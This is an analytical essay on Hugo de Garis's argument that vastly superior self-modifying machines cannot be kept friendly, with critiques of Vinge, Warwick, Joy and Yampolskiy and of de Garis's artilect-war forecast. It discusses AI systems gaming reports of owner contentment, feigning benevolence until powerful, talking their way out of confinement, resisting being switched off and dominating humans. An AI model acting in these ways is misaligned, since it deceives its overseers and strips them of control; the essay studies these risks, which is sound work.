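Another part of the rejoinder is that a machine with a definite but wrong goal would defend it for the same reasons it would defend a good one. For example, engineers might breed household robots by how content the owners report being. The winning robots might care about contentment, or they might care only about the reports. While the robots are fairly simple, both goals produce the same behaviour, since the easiest way to get a good report is to do the ironing. A much cleverer robot that cared only about reports could find easier ways, such as frightening the owner or filling in the form itself. It would understand perfectly well that its makers had meant contentment, but it would have no more reason to switch to their goal than Gandhi has to take the pill.

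Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen if nobody intervened. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes researchers with shallow insight who build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. It becomes more capable, but its values drift until it is smart enough to guarantee that later changes preserve them, and the values it has at that point become permanent. Tests may not catch the problem in time. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that AIs bred under evolutionary pressure would tend to value their own reproduction above supporting humans, and that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it. A method that keeps whatever scores well cannot distinguish such an AI from a friendly one.

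All of this assumes that the builders cannot see inside their machines. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, disputes that this must remain true. It criticizes researchers who seem resigned to black boxes, and proposes extracting what a neural network has learned and turning it into formal descriptions that people can reason about. If that worked for a machine's goals, de Garis's rejoinder would be much weaker. But the method would have to work before the machine could change itself, or at least before it could hide things.

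### A million changes in a row

De Garis's argument from mutation requires only a small chance of damage, repeated many times. It applies even if the machine has no motive to become unfriendly and its original goal contained no mistake. Yudkowsky and his colleagues recognized the difficulty when they wrote that an AI may have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic one. Neither side gave figures for the risk, but a simple model with made-up numbers shows how demanding this requirement is.

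Suppose that each change has an independent chance p of corrupting the machine's goal, and that nothing repairs the damage. The goal then survives n changes with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and the machine makes a million changes, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent over those million changes, p must be about one in a hundred million. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wanted guarantees that would hold through a billion successive changes, which is far harder.

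| Chance of corruption per change (p) | Goal survives a million changes | Goal survives a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | practically never |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.999% | 99% |

If the changes never stop, any fixed risk p above zero means the goal will eventually fail, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls towards zero. The goal has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the first change carries a risk of 0.5 per cent and every later one half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 1 per cent. If the risks are instead 1 per cent, then a half of 1 per cent, then a third, a quarter and so on, their sum grows without limit and the goal is certain to fail eventually, even though each change is safer than the last. But after a million changes the goal would still have about an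 87 per cent chance of surviving, and that chance would not fall to a half until roughly 10³⁰ changes. De Garis could say that this is no guarantee, but most people would accept it.

How small anyone can make p depends on the kind of error. Engineers have good methods for dealing with cosmic rays and other hardware faults. A machine can store three copies of its goal, compare them regularly, and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of damage between two comparisons, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 3p², or three in a trillion. Over a million comparisons that adds up to about three in a million, and more copies would reduce it further. A machine can also use a checksum, a short number calculated from the stored data that will almost certainly stop matching if the data changes. These methods assume that faults affect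 the copies independently, and a flaw in the comparing circuit would defeat them. Even so, the argument from cosmic rays is de Garis's weakest, because it would apply to any long-running computer and engineers already design for such faults.

Copying does not protect against a mistaken redesign. Suppose the machine replaces its concept of a human being with a faster version that happens to leave out people in comas. If it installs this version in all three copies, the copies will agree and the new checksum will match, even though the goal has changed. Error checking can show that a copy matches the original, but not that the original is right. Several independent reviewers inside the machine might help, but they will all approve the redesign if they share the misunderstanding that produced it.

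Testing doesn't get p low enough either. To be 95 per cent sure that a kind of change goes wrong less than once in a hundred million times, somebody would have to watch about 300 million such changes without seeing a failure, and be able to recognize one. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion about evolutionary algorithms, the method de Garis had spent his career on, when he introduced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft paper he wrote with his colleague Marcello Herreshoff. He said that such an algorithm's average score on a set of test problems is not a suitable check for changes that could affect a machine's goals.

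Yudkowsky looked to proof because its risk doesn't build up in the same way. If the axioms are true and the proofs are correct, the conclusion is as safe after a billion steps as after one. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms are false, the machine takes that risk once, not again with every change. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the part of the risk that is independent for each change, which makes (1 − p)ⁿ shrink, and he denied that he was chasing "absolute safety-feeling".

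Proving that a machine will stay safe as it changes itself turned out to be hard even in theory. Suppose a machine changes itself only after proving that the change is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The natural way to approve the successor is to show that whatever it proves safe really is safe. But the successor reasons from the same axioms, so the machine would have to show that everything provable from its own axioms is true. By Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can show that about itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle for idealized machines that reason by strict logic. They had no general solution for machines that reason with probabilities, as a machine in the real world would have to.

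A machine also cannot avoid the problem by checking everything its successor will do, because a cleverer successor is as unpredictable to it as Kasparov's chess moves are to Yudkowsky. *Vingean Reflection*, another MIRI paper, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent later versions of itself. The first machine is then in roughly the position de Garis said its makers would be in, though it can at least read its successor's design.

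### Calling a problem impossible

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky complained that people hear about Friendly AI and immediately declare it impossible. He argued that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach that anyone has thought of or ever will think of, so a single success refutes it. People have also called heavier-than-air flight and going to the Moon impossible. He added that the claim about friendliness covers every possible mind, including human ones, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". He thought people should study a challenge in the best available technical detail before giving up on it, especially when so much depends on the answer.

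The passage is now best known from *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which quotes it at length and agrees that the problem deserves study but argues, against the passage's hope, that nobody can solve it. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that somebody has derived a proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used it in the weaker sense, and one of Yampolskiy's epigraphs quotes the young Yudkowsky insisting that "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!"

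De Garis also used the word in the weaker sense. He had far more practical experience of building things nobody understands than most people who have written on the subject, so his failure to see a way around the problem is some evidence that one is hard to find. But he looked mainly at machines built by his own method, and he dismissed the institute's alternative without working through it. Nice human beings are a weak counterexample to his claim, since they are neither vastly superior to other people nor able to rewrite their own brains. The warning also doesn't show that the problem has a solution, and Yampolskiy points out that nobody has published a rigorous argument that it does. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that friendliness is achievable but that "no one will get around to solving it in time".

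### What is left of the infeasibility claim

De Garis's arguments do not support the idea that a vastly superior machine would probably turn hostile. The mosquito comparison shows only that a cleverer species can be careless about a simpler one. The case for expecting harm rests on Yudkowsky's argument about scarce resources, which de Garis came close to making.

His arguments do show that nobody could reasonably be confident that one kind of machine would stay friendly. If builders breed or train a system whose goals they can't identify, then let it rewrite itself until it is far beyond them, they have no record of similar machines to go on and no understanding of why it should behave well. Its goals may be wrong from the start, and any that are right have to survive a long series of redesigns, any of which could go wrong. The builders can't rely on the system to preserve its goals, because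 it may begin to do so only after those goals have been damaged.

De Garis's argument doesn't extend to every machine somebody might build. If people could build one with a goal they had chosen and could inspect, and with a sound way of checking changes before making them, its reasons for keeping that goal would be good grounds for confidence. They might even amount to a guarantee in the looser sense of a risk too small to matter. Nobody has built such a machine or proved that one will stay friendly, so nobody can yet give the proof de Garis asked for, but he did not show that nobody ever will.

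To extend his argument from machines like his own to all machines, de Garis had to claim that nobody can reach that level of intelligence without evolving systems they don't understand. This is a prediction about engineering, which he supported mainly by citing the size and complexity of the brain. Even if people could in principle build artilects they understand, the first ones might still be evolved if that method is faster.

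## Why did he expect war, and why did he keep building?

De Garis expected people who accepted his argument to split over what to do about it. Some, whom he called Terrans, would conclude that nobody must ever build an artilect. Others, the Cosmists, would accept the risk and want to build one. He saw no stable middle ground, and he predicted that late in the twenty-first century the two sides would fight a war in which billions of people died.

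### The case for striking first

In his book draft, de Garis granted that the chance of artilects exterminating humanity "may be remote". But he thought the Terrans would insist on zero risk and forbid the machines altogether, because the whole species was at stake.

That policy fails if even one group ignores it. The Terrans could not let the Cosmists leave Earth, because artilects built on a distant planet could come back. So the Terrans would come to think it reasonable to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of other people. De Garis compared them to someone who shoots a burglar who is killing his family. The comparison makes the Terrans' case look stronger than it is, since the burglar has already started killing and the Cosmists might never hurt anyone.

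The Terrans would also have to act early. In his 2008 paper, de Garis described a "first strike" window that closes once artilects exist, because people could no longer win. The Terrans would have at least an even chance against the Cosmists, who are only human. But the Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they would arm themselves in advance. That would give the Terrans another reason to hurry, even if neither side wanted a war.

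De Garis described how things might get that far, and warned that the later parts were speculation. Household robots get cleverer every year, until their owners begin to wonder where it will stop. Then something goes wrong, perhaps a robot poisoning its owners' drinks, or a network of machines threatening to shut down millions of others unless its programmers give it better hardware. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations tries to impose one. A country whose economy depends on selling robots, perhaps Japan, refuses. Countries with a ban start spying on their own researchers, since someone may be able to build a banned machine in a basement. Terran extremists sabotage companies and assassinate their bosses.

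In the story, a few hundred Cosmists then move to an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order. They build artilects there, along with weapons to deter an attack, such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroy human brains. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other much as the United States and the Soviet Union did, until somebody attacks. By 2008 de Garis had changed the story so that the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and start a purge, which the Cosmists expected.

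De Garis thought the details hardly mattered because many routes led to the same war. But every route requires machines to be clever enough to frighten people for years before they are clever enough to win. He told Bayley, who interviewed him for Vice, that he rejected the Terminator scenario of humans against machines because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. When a correspondent asked what would happen if progress were too quick for that alarm to build, de Garis conceded that there would be no debate and no artilect war, except perhaps one between artilects and humans. He thought the public would need only five to ten years to react, and he expected it to have decades. Zweibelson, a military theorist, is among those who now expect much less time. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University's press, he forecast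 AI beyond human ability within a decade or less, which would barely give the Terrans time to organize.

The Terrans also may not gain much by fighting. De Garis expected that if they won, a new generation of Cosmists would try again, and that there might be several such wars "until eventually the Cosmists win", so a war would not eliminate the risk. If the chance of extermination is 1 per cent and the world has 10 billion people, the expected loss is 100 million lives, far fewer than in a war that certainly kills 3 billion. A Terran could still prefer the war because extinction would also prevent all future generations. De Garis's own defence was that humanity has a better chance of surviving a war among humans than a decision by artilects to kill everybody. That is true, but he was comparing a war he thought nearly certain with an extermination he thought might be unlikely.

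### Would politicians ban artilects?

In his 2012 attack on the Singularity Institute, de Garis argued that its work was politically pointless. 33rd Square quotes him as writing, "To a Terran politician, artilects are never to be built, period!" He expected politicians to outlaw the machines before anyone could build them, whatever the institute promised, so he saw no reason to fund it. This follows from the demand for zero risk, because a politician who can't check a proof of friendliness has to take the risk of trusting the people who wrote it.

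But in his book de Garis had given a strong reason to expect the opposite. He thought the United States and China would compete to build intelligent weapons, and that neither would risk stopping while the other continued. Public pressure might slow commercial research, but governments would protect their weapons laboratories even if most voters were "screaming against" them. In his story every country probably adopts a ban eventually, but only after a series of disasters and a long struggle. The 2012 argument leaves out the arms race, the disasters and the struggle.

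33rd Square objected that bans on technology don't last, because somebody will break them. De Garis himself predicted that a ban would fail, because his Cosmists would go underground and keep working. If somebody is going to build an artilect illegally, a safe design would be very useful. His prediction is therefore a reason to fund the institute's research, provided that the research could succeed.

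### Why not become the machines?

Readers kept proposing a compromise. If people gradually added artificial parts to their own brains, they might become artilects themselves, and there would be no Terrans left to fight. De Garis called people who wanted this "Cyborgs."

He thought the plan could work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, and he was sure it wouldn't. Rich countries could afford the change sooner than poor ones, and millions of people would find it repellent. The capacity he expected of future hardware made the problem worse. He imagined a mother who adds a grain of it to her newborn's brain. Because the grain would swamp the human part, he thought she would in effect have killed her baby and put an "artilect in human disguise" in its place. Other people could not recognize such a child by sight, which would make the Terrans more suspicious of everybody. He concluded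 that Cyborgs would bring the first strike closer.

His example goes straight from an ordinary baby to a creature a trillion times more capable. Early implants would presumably do much less, and de Garis pointed out that a patient with a pacemaker is already a cyborg in a sense. He conceded that the distinction between Cyborgs and artilects would matter while the human and artificial parts of a brain were of comparable power. He also thought that many people would have their brains copied into computers to become immortal, and that Terrans might find these copies less alien than pure artilects. He admitted that he had put the Cyborgs in the Cosmist camp partly to keep his scenario simple. His point about unequal rates still holds, because even if a world with some slightly enhanced people were peaceful, nothing would oblige the most ambitious to stop there.

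### Gigadeath

De Garis used the word "gigadeath" for the death of billions of people. A graph in his 2008 paper shows that major wars killed 1 million people in the Napoleonic era, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and got billions, which he called the characteristic number of deaths for any major war of that time.

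Three data points can't support this extrapolation. If deaths grow by a constant percentage each year, a curve drawn through the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and the end of the Second World War in 1945 doubles roughly every twenty years, so small changes in the starting figures make a large difference by 2090. De Garis's figure of 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars is also low, because estimates that include civilians usually run to several million. The table shows how the projection changes if the true figure was 4 million.

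| Napoleonic Wars | Second World War | Deaths in a major war of 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 3.9 billion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 17 billion |
| 4 million | 50 million | 0.8 billion |
| 4 million | 100 million | 3.6 billion |

The figure in the second row is more people than the Earth is likely to have. A curve drawn through the two world wars alone, with 100 million deaths in the second war, gives more than 500 billion deaths, several times the number of people who have ever lived. A straight line through de Garis's figures for 1815 and 1945 gives only 100 to 200 million. We can't tell from the points alone whether a line or a curve is right.

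De Garis also chose which wars to include. He left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and killed something like 20 million people. With it on the graph, the First World War would not look like an increase over the previous half-century. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become vastly more destructive. One common explanation is that nuclear weapons have made the great powers afraid to fight each other, in which case deadlier weapons can make large wars rarer. De Garis was not careful with his totals either. In 2001 he wrote that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century, and in 2008 he put the figure at 300 million.

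None of this rules out a war that kills billions. A full nuclear exchange might kill that many, mostly through famine. But the evidence for this comes from studies of weapons and harvests, which don't cover whether people would use those weapons in a conflict over artilects.

### A show of hands

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that highly advanced ones might decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 per cent did, and he took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

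The votes are weak evidence that people would go to war over artilects. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines don't represent the public, and these audiences had just heard the case from a speaker who hoped artilects would be built. De Garis reported typical splits, but not how many audiences he polled or how large they were. Raising a hand about a distant possibility commits no one to anything, so it reveals little about what people would fight for. He also noticed that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent". If audiences split evenly because most members were undecided, few of them would probably fight for either side.

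He didn't entirely believe the votes. In the book, his gut feeling was that "when push really comes to shove" most people would side with the Terrans, because fear is such a powerful emotion. This matters to his forecast because a quick Terran victory would be much more plausible if the Cosmists were a small minority. Such a victory, killing a few million Cosmists and nobody else, was one of the eight peaceful or less deadly outcomes he considered. He dismissed it because he expected the two camps to become aware of the problem in roughly equal numbers, with time to prepare. A small Cosmist minority would also make it much more plausible that the police could enforce a ban without any war, although he thought a few hundred determined builders might be enough to defeat one.

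### A religion with an uncertain heaven

Readers have also noticed that de Garis's scheme resembles a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, places de Garis among writers on robotics whose work he calls "Apocalyptic AI". In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: a sense of alienation in this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies so that they can live there. He found the same pattern in popular books on robotics, where evolution and technology replace God, the limits of the body replace sin, and uploading a mind into a computer replaces resurrection.

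This reading relies mainly on texts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who both expected people to live forever as software. But Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, also cites de Garis's book several times. De Garis complains about how little human minds and lives amount to. He suggests that the rise of artilects may be written into the laws of physics, and he considers it morally good. He openly called Cosmism a "scientist's religion", and Geraci credits such writers with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims.

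De Garis's story does not fully match the ancient texts, in which God defeats evil and the faithful enter the new kingdom. His gods may kill the faithful, and he offers most people no salvation. He thought some people would turn themselves into artilects, but he doubted that much of the human being would be left. His final battle also has no righteous side, since he thought both camps had powerful arguments.

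Geraci's reading helps explain why the forecast involves one great choice, two camps and a last war. It can't show whether the forecast is true, and Geraci says these promises matter to public debate whether or not they are plausible. But anyone who finds the story compelling has some reason to ask how much of its appeal comes from its familiar plot rather than the evidence.

### "Publicly I'm Terran"

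For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing one, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for telling everyone else to choose. In the book draft he answered, "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He wanted humanity to have the chance to stop people like him, but he hoped it wouldn't.

He explained his private view with a story. A visitor from space with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago, when the only life is bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into creatures with many cells. Plants, animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. Complex life was "no picnic for the bacteria", which it ate in enormous numbers, but most people are glad it evolved. He thought that if humanity refused to build artilects, it would prevent them from existing just as the visitor prevented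 complex life.

The story is persuasive partly because its listeners are human, and humans naturally approve of an outcome that produced them. They look back on bacteria as artilects might one day look back on humans. As far as anybody knows, bacteria also had no plans to lose and no concern for their descendants, whereas humans have both.

De Garis felt the other side strongly. The Nazis had gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he had lived with the consequences of genocide for years. He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain, and the thought that they might call him the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He asked himself whether he would go on if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. He answered that his cold Cosmist side would push ahead, but his human side found the idea totally repulsive, and he would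 have to learn to live with the dilemma. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay from the same year, de Garis (2001) went further, writing that the extinction of humanity would matter less to him than artilects never being born. He admitted that in human terms this was monstrous.

He also had practical reasons for carrying on. He thought human-level machines were many decades away, and that for the next 30 or 40 years artificial brains would clean houses, teach children and do dangerous jobs. Stopping in 2001 would have meant giving up those benefits. He also doubted that his stopping would make a difference, given the money and military interest behind the research, and he thought the builders were best placed to see the danger coming and warn everybody else.

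This plan has a serious flaw, which follows from predictions in his own book. He wanted society to enjoy the useful machines first and decide about the dangerous ones later. But he also predicted that by then artificial brains would be the basis of the world economy, and that the industry and the armed forces would resist any attempt to stop. Each useful machine would make the later choice harder, and his own work was helping to create the conditions in which he expected humanity to lose the power to decide.

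According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), a summary of a new interview, de Garis remains torn. Current AI systems impress him so much that he treats them almost as intellectual companions, but he still doubts that people can guarantee long-term control of machines that keep improving themselves.

### The politics of 2025 and 2026

De Garis was right that the question would enter politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and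 Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. De Garis had expected new political parties to form around the issue, but so far the people who want a ban come from both the Republican and Democratic parties.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The exact figures deserve some caution, because a campaign group commissioned the poll and it asked about something that doesn't exist yet. Still, the result is far from de Garis's even split, probably in part because the questions differed. He insisted that the choice was binary and asked his audiences to say yes or no to a known risk. The poll also let people choose to wait until somebody had dealt with the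 risk, as many naturally would.

Governments have not behaved like his Terran politicians. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. This is closer to the argument in de Garis's book, that economic interests and rivalry with China would hold back a ban, than to his confident 2012 prediction.

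The people building AI today don't fit his scheme very well either. His Cosmists accept that artilects may kill everybody and think building them is worth the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They kept building, but they justify it by saying that they can manage the risk and that people would benefit. They warn about the technology while building it, as de Garis did, and so resemble him more than his fanatical Cosmists.

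The main public dispute is about whether the machines can be made safe and who should have to show it before anyone goes further. De Garis thought he had settled the first question. If he was right, the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* can never be met, and what looks like a pause is a permanent ban. The ban would apply even to a reliably kind superintelligence that people could not control, because the statement requires control as well as safety. Someone who expects scientists to solve the problem in twenty years and someone who is sure they never will can both sign it today, and they would find out how much they disagree when a laboratory announced a solution.

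## Who else argued that superior machines could not be controlled?

Other people who, unlike de Garis, had never evolved circuits reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Some thought that nobody could confine a superior machine, or switch it off without unacceptable consequences. Others thought that competition would favour the dangerous machines. More recently, a computer scientist has claimed to have proved that such machines cannot be controlled, and the advocates of Friendly AI have themselves come to expect disaster.

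### Locks and rules

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought the old rules would stop applying after it. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use such machines safely by physically confining them or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither method would work.

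Vinge argued against confinement with a thought experiment. A prisoner is locked in his house with only a limited data link to his masters, who think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge argued that over some years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. If his masters took five minutes over a message, he would have more than nine years to plan his answer. De Garis made much the same point when he argued that an isolated artilect could bribe its keepers. But Vinge's prisoner is a person who naturally wants to get out, so the thought experiment doesn't show whether a machine would want to escape. It does show that confinement is a poor defence against a clever machine that wants to leave.

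Vinge called a mind like the prisoner's, human but faster, only weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would be something more, but found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. The same doubt applies to de Garis's figure of a trillion trillion.

Vinge objected to rules on economic grounds. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so people competing with each other would choose the more dangerous machine. Unlike de Garis, he did not claim that building in such rules was impossible.

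This depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's ability, and Vinge gave no estimate. An army at war might not give up even 1 per cent. A hospital probably would, since its managers also care about patients' safety. Airlines accept many rules that make flying slower and more expensive, but governments impose those rules on all of them, and Vinge did not think governments could do the same for automation. He thought each advance in automation brought such a compelling advantage that forbidding such advances by law "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

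So he looked for ways to influence how the Singularity would begin, because small changes at the start could affect its course. He recommended more work on what he called Intelligence Amplification, making people cleverer with computers through better networks, mixed human and computer teams in chess tournaments, and eventually direct links to the brain. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than AI. By the end of the essay he no longer thought so, because amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite", and a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive. Still, in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters".

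### Machines that people can't afford to switch off

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was much surer of the outcome. Warwick (1997) reasoned in *Come in humans, your time is up* that humans dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent inhabitants, that machines will become more intelligent than humans, and that machines will then dominate. He expected machines to farm humans and perhaps keep them as pets.

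Warwick thought people couldn't resist superior machines because machine intelligence can be spread over a network that people depend on. Intelligence alone would not be enough. If somebody were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, he joked, the rest of us could drop this person in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. But people who depend on machines can't safely switch them off, even if the off switch works. Nobody could switch off the Internet, he wrote, and a country that switched off its automated defences in a crisis would be at the mercy of an enemy that had not.

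This part of his argument has held up well, and it does not require a superintelligence or even a hostile machine. The first part has held up less well. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby (2000) criticized both Warwick and de Garis, pointing out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies. Getting power takes things other than intelligence, including effort. Whitby thought that nearly all such writers had failed to explain why machines would make that effort, and suspected them of unconsciously projecting human motives onto robots.

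The point about politics is weaker than it looks, because it compares people with other people. A prime minister and a cleverer physicist differ far less in intelligence than humans and chimpanzees do, and humans' greater intelligence has given them a great deal of power. Whitby's question about motives is harder to dismiss. Warwick answered in his book that among machines that alter themselves, any that happened to acquire a will to survive would resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's later argument about scarce resources gives another answer, and it doesn't assume that a machine wants to dominate anybody.

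Warwick's remedy was to connect people to machines. In a 1999 Salon interview, *Professor cyborg*, he said he had worn a capsule of electronics under the skin of his arm for nine days in 1998, so that doors opened and lights came on as he approached. He next planned to connect a computer to the nerves in his arm, and he hoped that later implants would raise human brainpower enough to keep up. According to a bookseller's description of his *March of the Machines*, he also called for a treaty against the spread of such machines.

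De Garis thought that implants would bring war closer. Warwick gave a different reason to doubt them when he told Salon that a person linked to a computer becomes something else, and that "your values and judgment will change". If so, people who save themselves by linking to computers may not care much about those who don't, and goal preservation becomes a problem for humans as well as machines.

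### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, became worried in 1998 after talking in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) was less concerned with intelligence than with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but a robot that can build more robots, or an engineered microbe, can become many. He also feared that small groups could cause such disasters with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons required.

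Joy thought that nobody could contain the danger. He had spent decades trying to make software reliable and had not succeeded, and he concluded that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities." He also doubted that defences would help. Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system to protect the living world from runaway microscopic machines, but Joy answered that it might attack the living world itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He thought that shields against dangerous robots would raise similar problems.

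Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His policy resembles that of de Garis's Terrans, but he hoped to achieve it by agreement. He had precedents in the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and in the international treaties that banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to expose colleagues who broke it. He admitted that inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, because these technologies, unlike nuclear bombs, would be mostly commercial.

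The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the treaty still has no system of inspections. Most countries have kept to it anyway, perhaps because biological weapons are not very useful to an army and nobody makes money from them, but intelligent machines are both useful to armies and profitable.

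Critics at the time mostly attacked Joy on the same ground. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay published on Extropy.org, called his idea unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Neither objection addresses Joy's claim that people can't design such things safely. If he was right, guidelines for designers would not help much.

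### "Please stop the car!"

Vinge, Warwick and Joy gave reasons to expect that humans would lose control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, sought to prove that nobody can have complete control. He asked how humanity could benefit from a superior intelligence while staying both safe and in control. He then distinguished four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

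- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

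The first car obeys its passenger and may get them killed. The last car may be right about the workout, but its passenger no longer decides anything. Yampolskiy thinks the two in between only trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither, so humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He also considers a fifth kind, Warwick's mixture of human and machine, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the rest of the system eventually leaves out.

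Put like this, the middle of the range doesn't look so bad. A taxi driver who hears "stop the car" also looks for a safe place, and passengers don't feel they have lost control. Yampolskiy would say that far more is at stake with a superintelligence. But a passenger trusts the driver because his judgement about stopping usually matches hers, and the dispute has always been about whether people could build a machine like that.

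Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is a paradox. Suppose a perfectly obedient machine is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. Either way, it is not under explicit control. Yampolskiy took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Gödel's work on unprovable statements, and he regards the order as one of a family of similar orders.

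The argument shows only that no machine can carry out every order somebody could put into words, which is a very weak conclusion. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at a private has given a silly order, but he still commands the private, who can ask what he meant. Likewise, a machine that responds to a contradictory order by doing nothing and waiting for a better one is still under control.

In arguing against delegated control, Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He replies that those improved people would not be us. If the machine serves a distant descendant of present humanity, with different values, he argues, it will have to impose those values on living people or replace those people. He adds that the improved version might even decide that having children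 is wrong, and humanity would die out.

This is a real difficulty for Yudkowsky's proposal, but Yampolskiy wrongly extends it to every machine that gives advice, claiming that an adviser with the same values as ours would be useless. A patient and her doctor both want her to get better, and she goes to him because he knows more about how to do it. A machine could likewise share people's goals and be useful because it knows more than they do.

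Yampolskiy's best example is babies, who are not in charge but are much safer because far more intelligent creatures look after them. But evolution made parents care, and babies had no part in it. The example shows that friendliness can exist across a large gap in intelligence, but it doesn't show whether the weaker side can produce it on purpose. Yampolskiy also writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", whereas de Garis thought that people could rely on neither a machine's kindness nor its obedience.

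### Is 99.9 per cent safe enough?

Yampolskiy concludes that we can make AI "safer" but never 100 per cent safe, and that this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. With existential risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". It is easy to accept that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, since nothing else is either, but the claim that safer AI is not good enough needs its own argument.

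Joy tells a story that helps to test the claim that there is no such thing as partial safety. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, some of the physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and they went ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected loss was roughly 7,000 lives, which is a lot to risk on a test. If the calculation had come out at three in ten, any sane person would have cancelled the test. If there were no such thing as partial safety, both results would have called for the same decision.

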